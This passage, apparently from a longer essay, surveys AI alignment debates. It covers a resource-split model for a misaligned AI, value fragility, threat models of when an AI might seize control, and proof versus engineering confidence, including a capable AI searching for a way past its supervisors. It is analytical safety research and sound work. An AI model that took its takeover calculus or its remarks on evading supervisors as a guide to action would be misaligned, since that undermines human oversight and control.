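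The loss depends on what the difference is and on how quickly the value of extra resources declines. Suppose an AI system divides all available resources between human welfare, which has weight *w* in its values, and a project of its own, which has weight 1 − *w*. If people get a share *h*, the system chooses *h* to maximise

$$(1-w)\,f(1-h)+w\,f(h),$$

where *f* describes how value grows with resources. The table gives the share that people get.

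| How value grows with resources | *w* = 0 | *w* = 10% | *w* = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| As the square root of resources | 0% | 1.2% | 48% |
| As the logarithm of resources | 0% | 10% | 49% |

If value grows in proportion to resources, an AI system that gives human welfare nearly half the weight still leaves people nothing, because each unit of resources is worth slightly more in its own project. If extra resources add less and less value, even modest concern for people secures them a share. When resources are vast, a 1.2% share may be more than people could use. But if the system's values leave out human welfare entirely, people get nothing in any of these cases.

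Some differences in values are harmless because a future optimised for one set of values also satisfies the other. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a future full of them. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips or rocks.

The common example of a misaligned AI that wants only paperclips may make values look more fragile than they are, because that goal is nowhere near human values. A more realistic misaligned AI might try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have a slightly odd idea of what these words mean. Across a limited range of options, it might behave almost exactly as people would like, but a strong enough search could still find options that fit its odd idea and not the right one. For example, a superintelligent dog might replace people with better owners because it cares a great deal about something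 that only resembles people. As with any score, the danger depends on whether the error stays small on the options the search can reach.

Many people expect a future with several powerful agents to be less extreme than one with a single agent in charge. Having several agents might give a wider range of values some influence, but this wouldn't help people if none of the agents cared about them. Nobody seems to have made a strong case that having several agents would help.

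Not every argument about AI takeover depends on value fragility. If taking control were very easy, an AI system might do so even with excellent values, because control would help it achieve almost anything. If taking control were difficult and risky, the system would have to compare the future it expected under human control with the future it could create for itself. If its values were fragile, a future that people had optimised might look almost worthless to it, which would give it more reason to take the risk. A credible promise to share power could make trying to take control less attractive.

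*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that uncertainty should increase our concern. It reasons that a flaw engineers overlook in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than use less fuel, and that human flourishing is also a narrow target. Pope had objected to a similar argument from Yudkowsky, saying that people who are wrong about how hard a problem is should expect it to be easier than they thought. Pope's point applies to errors in a pessimistic forecast, while the rocket comparison applies to flaws in a design. The comparison also assumes that the target is narrow, which is the claim in dispute.

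Researchers could test part of the claim on current systems by training models on slightly different descriptions of good behaviour, increasing the selection pressure in stages, and asking people to rate the models' behaviour. If values are fragile, the models' behaviour should diverge and the ratings should fall as selection pressure increases. Results from current systems would still be weak evidence about a far stronger search.

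### Proof, understanding and the price of an attack

A commenter on Garrabrant's post objected to using mathematics as the standard for safety. The commenter wrote that in computer security it is practically impossible to prove anything useful secure, except the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Otherwise, security usually depends on physics and economics.

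For example, suppose each guess at a password costs an attacker a millionth of a cent. Finding a random 40-bit password would then cost about $5,500 on average, and finding an 80-bit password would cost about six quadrillion dollars. No attacker could afford the second search, even though nobody has proved that the password is safe. The commenter thought that security is about the difference between a probability of 99.99% and one of 1 − 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is still not certainty. It takes about 53 bits of selection to make a failure with a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> certain. Thirty bits could raise its probability to at most about one in nine million.

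Bensinger answered that the aim was understanding, not proof. He compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had developed calculus or orbital mechanics. With enough explosives and trial and error, they might eventually get something off the planet. To succeed on the first serious attempt, they would need the theory, mainly to understand what they were doing rather than to have a machine verify every part.

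He also quoted Soares, who did not expect an advanced AI's code to be bug-free or proven safe, but was worried about small early decisions with lasting consequences. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and that decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

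The commenter agreed that people should understand these systems deeply, but pointed out that for rockets that understanding comes from physics. A rocket engineer can ignore gravitational waves because their effect is tiny, whereas a mathematician can't ignore a function that breaks a general theorem, however unusual it is. This is a fair criticism of Garrabrant's contrast between scientists and mathematicians. But the engineer can safely ignore gravitational waves partly because nothing searches for launches where they would matter.

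Bridge design is a better comparison. The rules for building bridges work well when engineers are trying to build a good bridge. They might not stop a designer who wanted a particular hidden fault and could choose any design that complied with the rules. The fact that other bridges built under those rules have stood for decades would be poor evidence that this designer's bridge was safe.

High confidence can be enough even without a proof. A commenter on *Why theorems?* imagines an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and would be comfortable switching it on. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But optimisation can't amplify this doubt, because it is about a fixed fact, like the doubt in Garrabrant's number puzzle. People may also be unsure whether a neural network has any failing inputs, but they rarely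 have evidence as strong as that for Goldbach's conjecture.

Cryptographers have had a similar dispute over "provable security". Some consider the phrase a contradiction in terms, though they accept that writing proofs imposes useful discipline, while others think this criticism is plainly wrong. A typical proof shows that anyone who broke a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for years. This limits where an attack could come from, though it doesn't rule one out.

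The economic argument has a similar gap, because the cost of guessing a password does not matter to someone who can bypass the login page. Expense can limit a blind search, but only knowing how the system works can give much assurance that there is no cheaper route. Bensinger's case for requiring this understanding is therefore strongest when the search is informed, as it would be if a highly capable AI were looking for a way past its supervisors.

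There may not be time to gain that understanding. Commenting on another mathematical research programme, Shah agreed that the stakes justify aiming for high reliability, but thought that reaching the programme's intended level of rigour would take much more time than people have. Yudkowsky doesn't expect theory to solve the problem either. In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he wrote that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before continuing.

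Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. How much theory they need depends on how well those lessons carry over from weak systems to strong ones. Researchers could test how well they carry over by predicting the failures of each new generation of systems from experiments on the one before, and recording how often the predictions were wrong.
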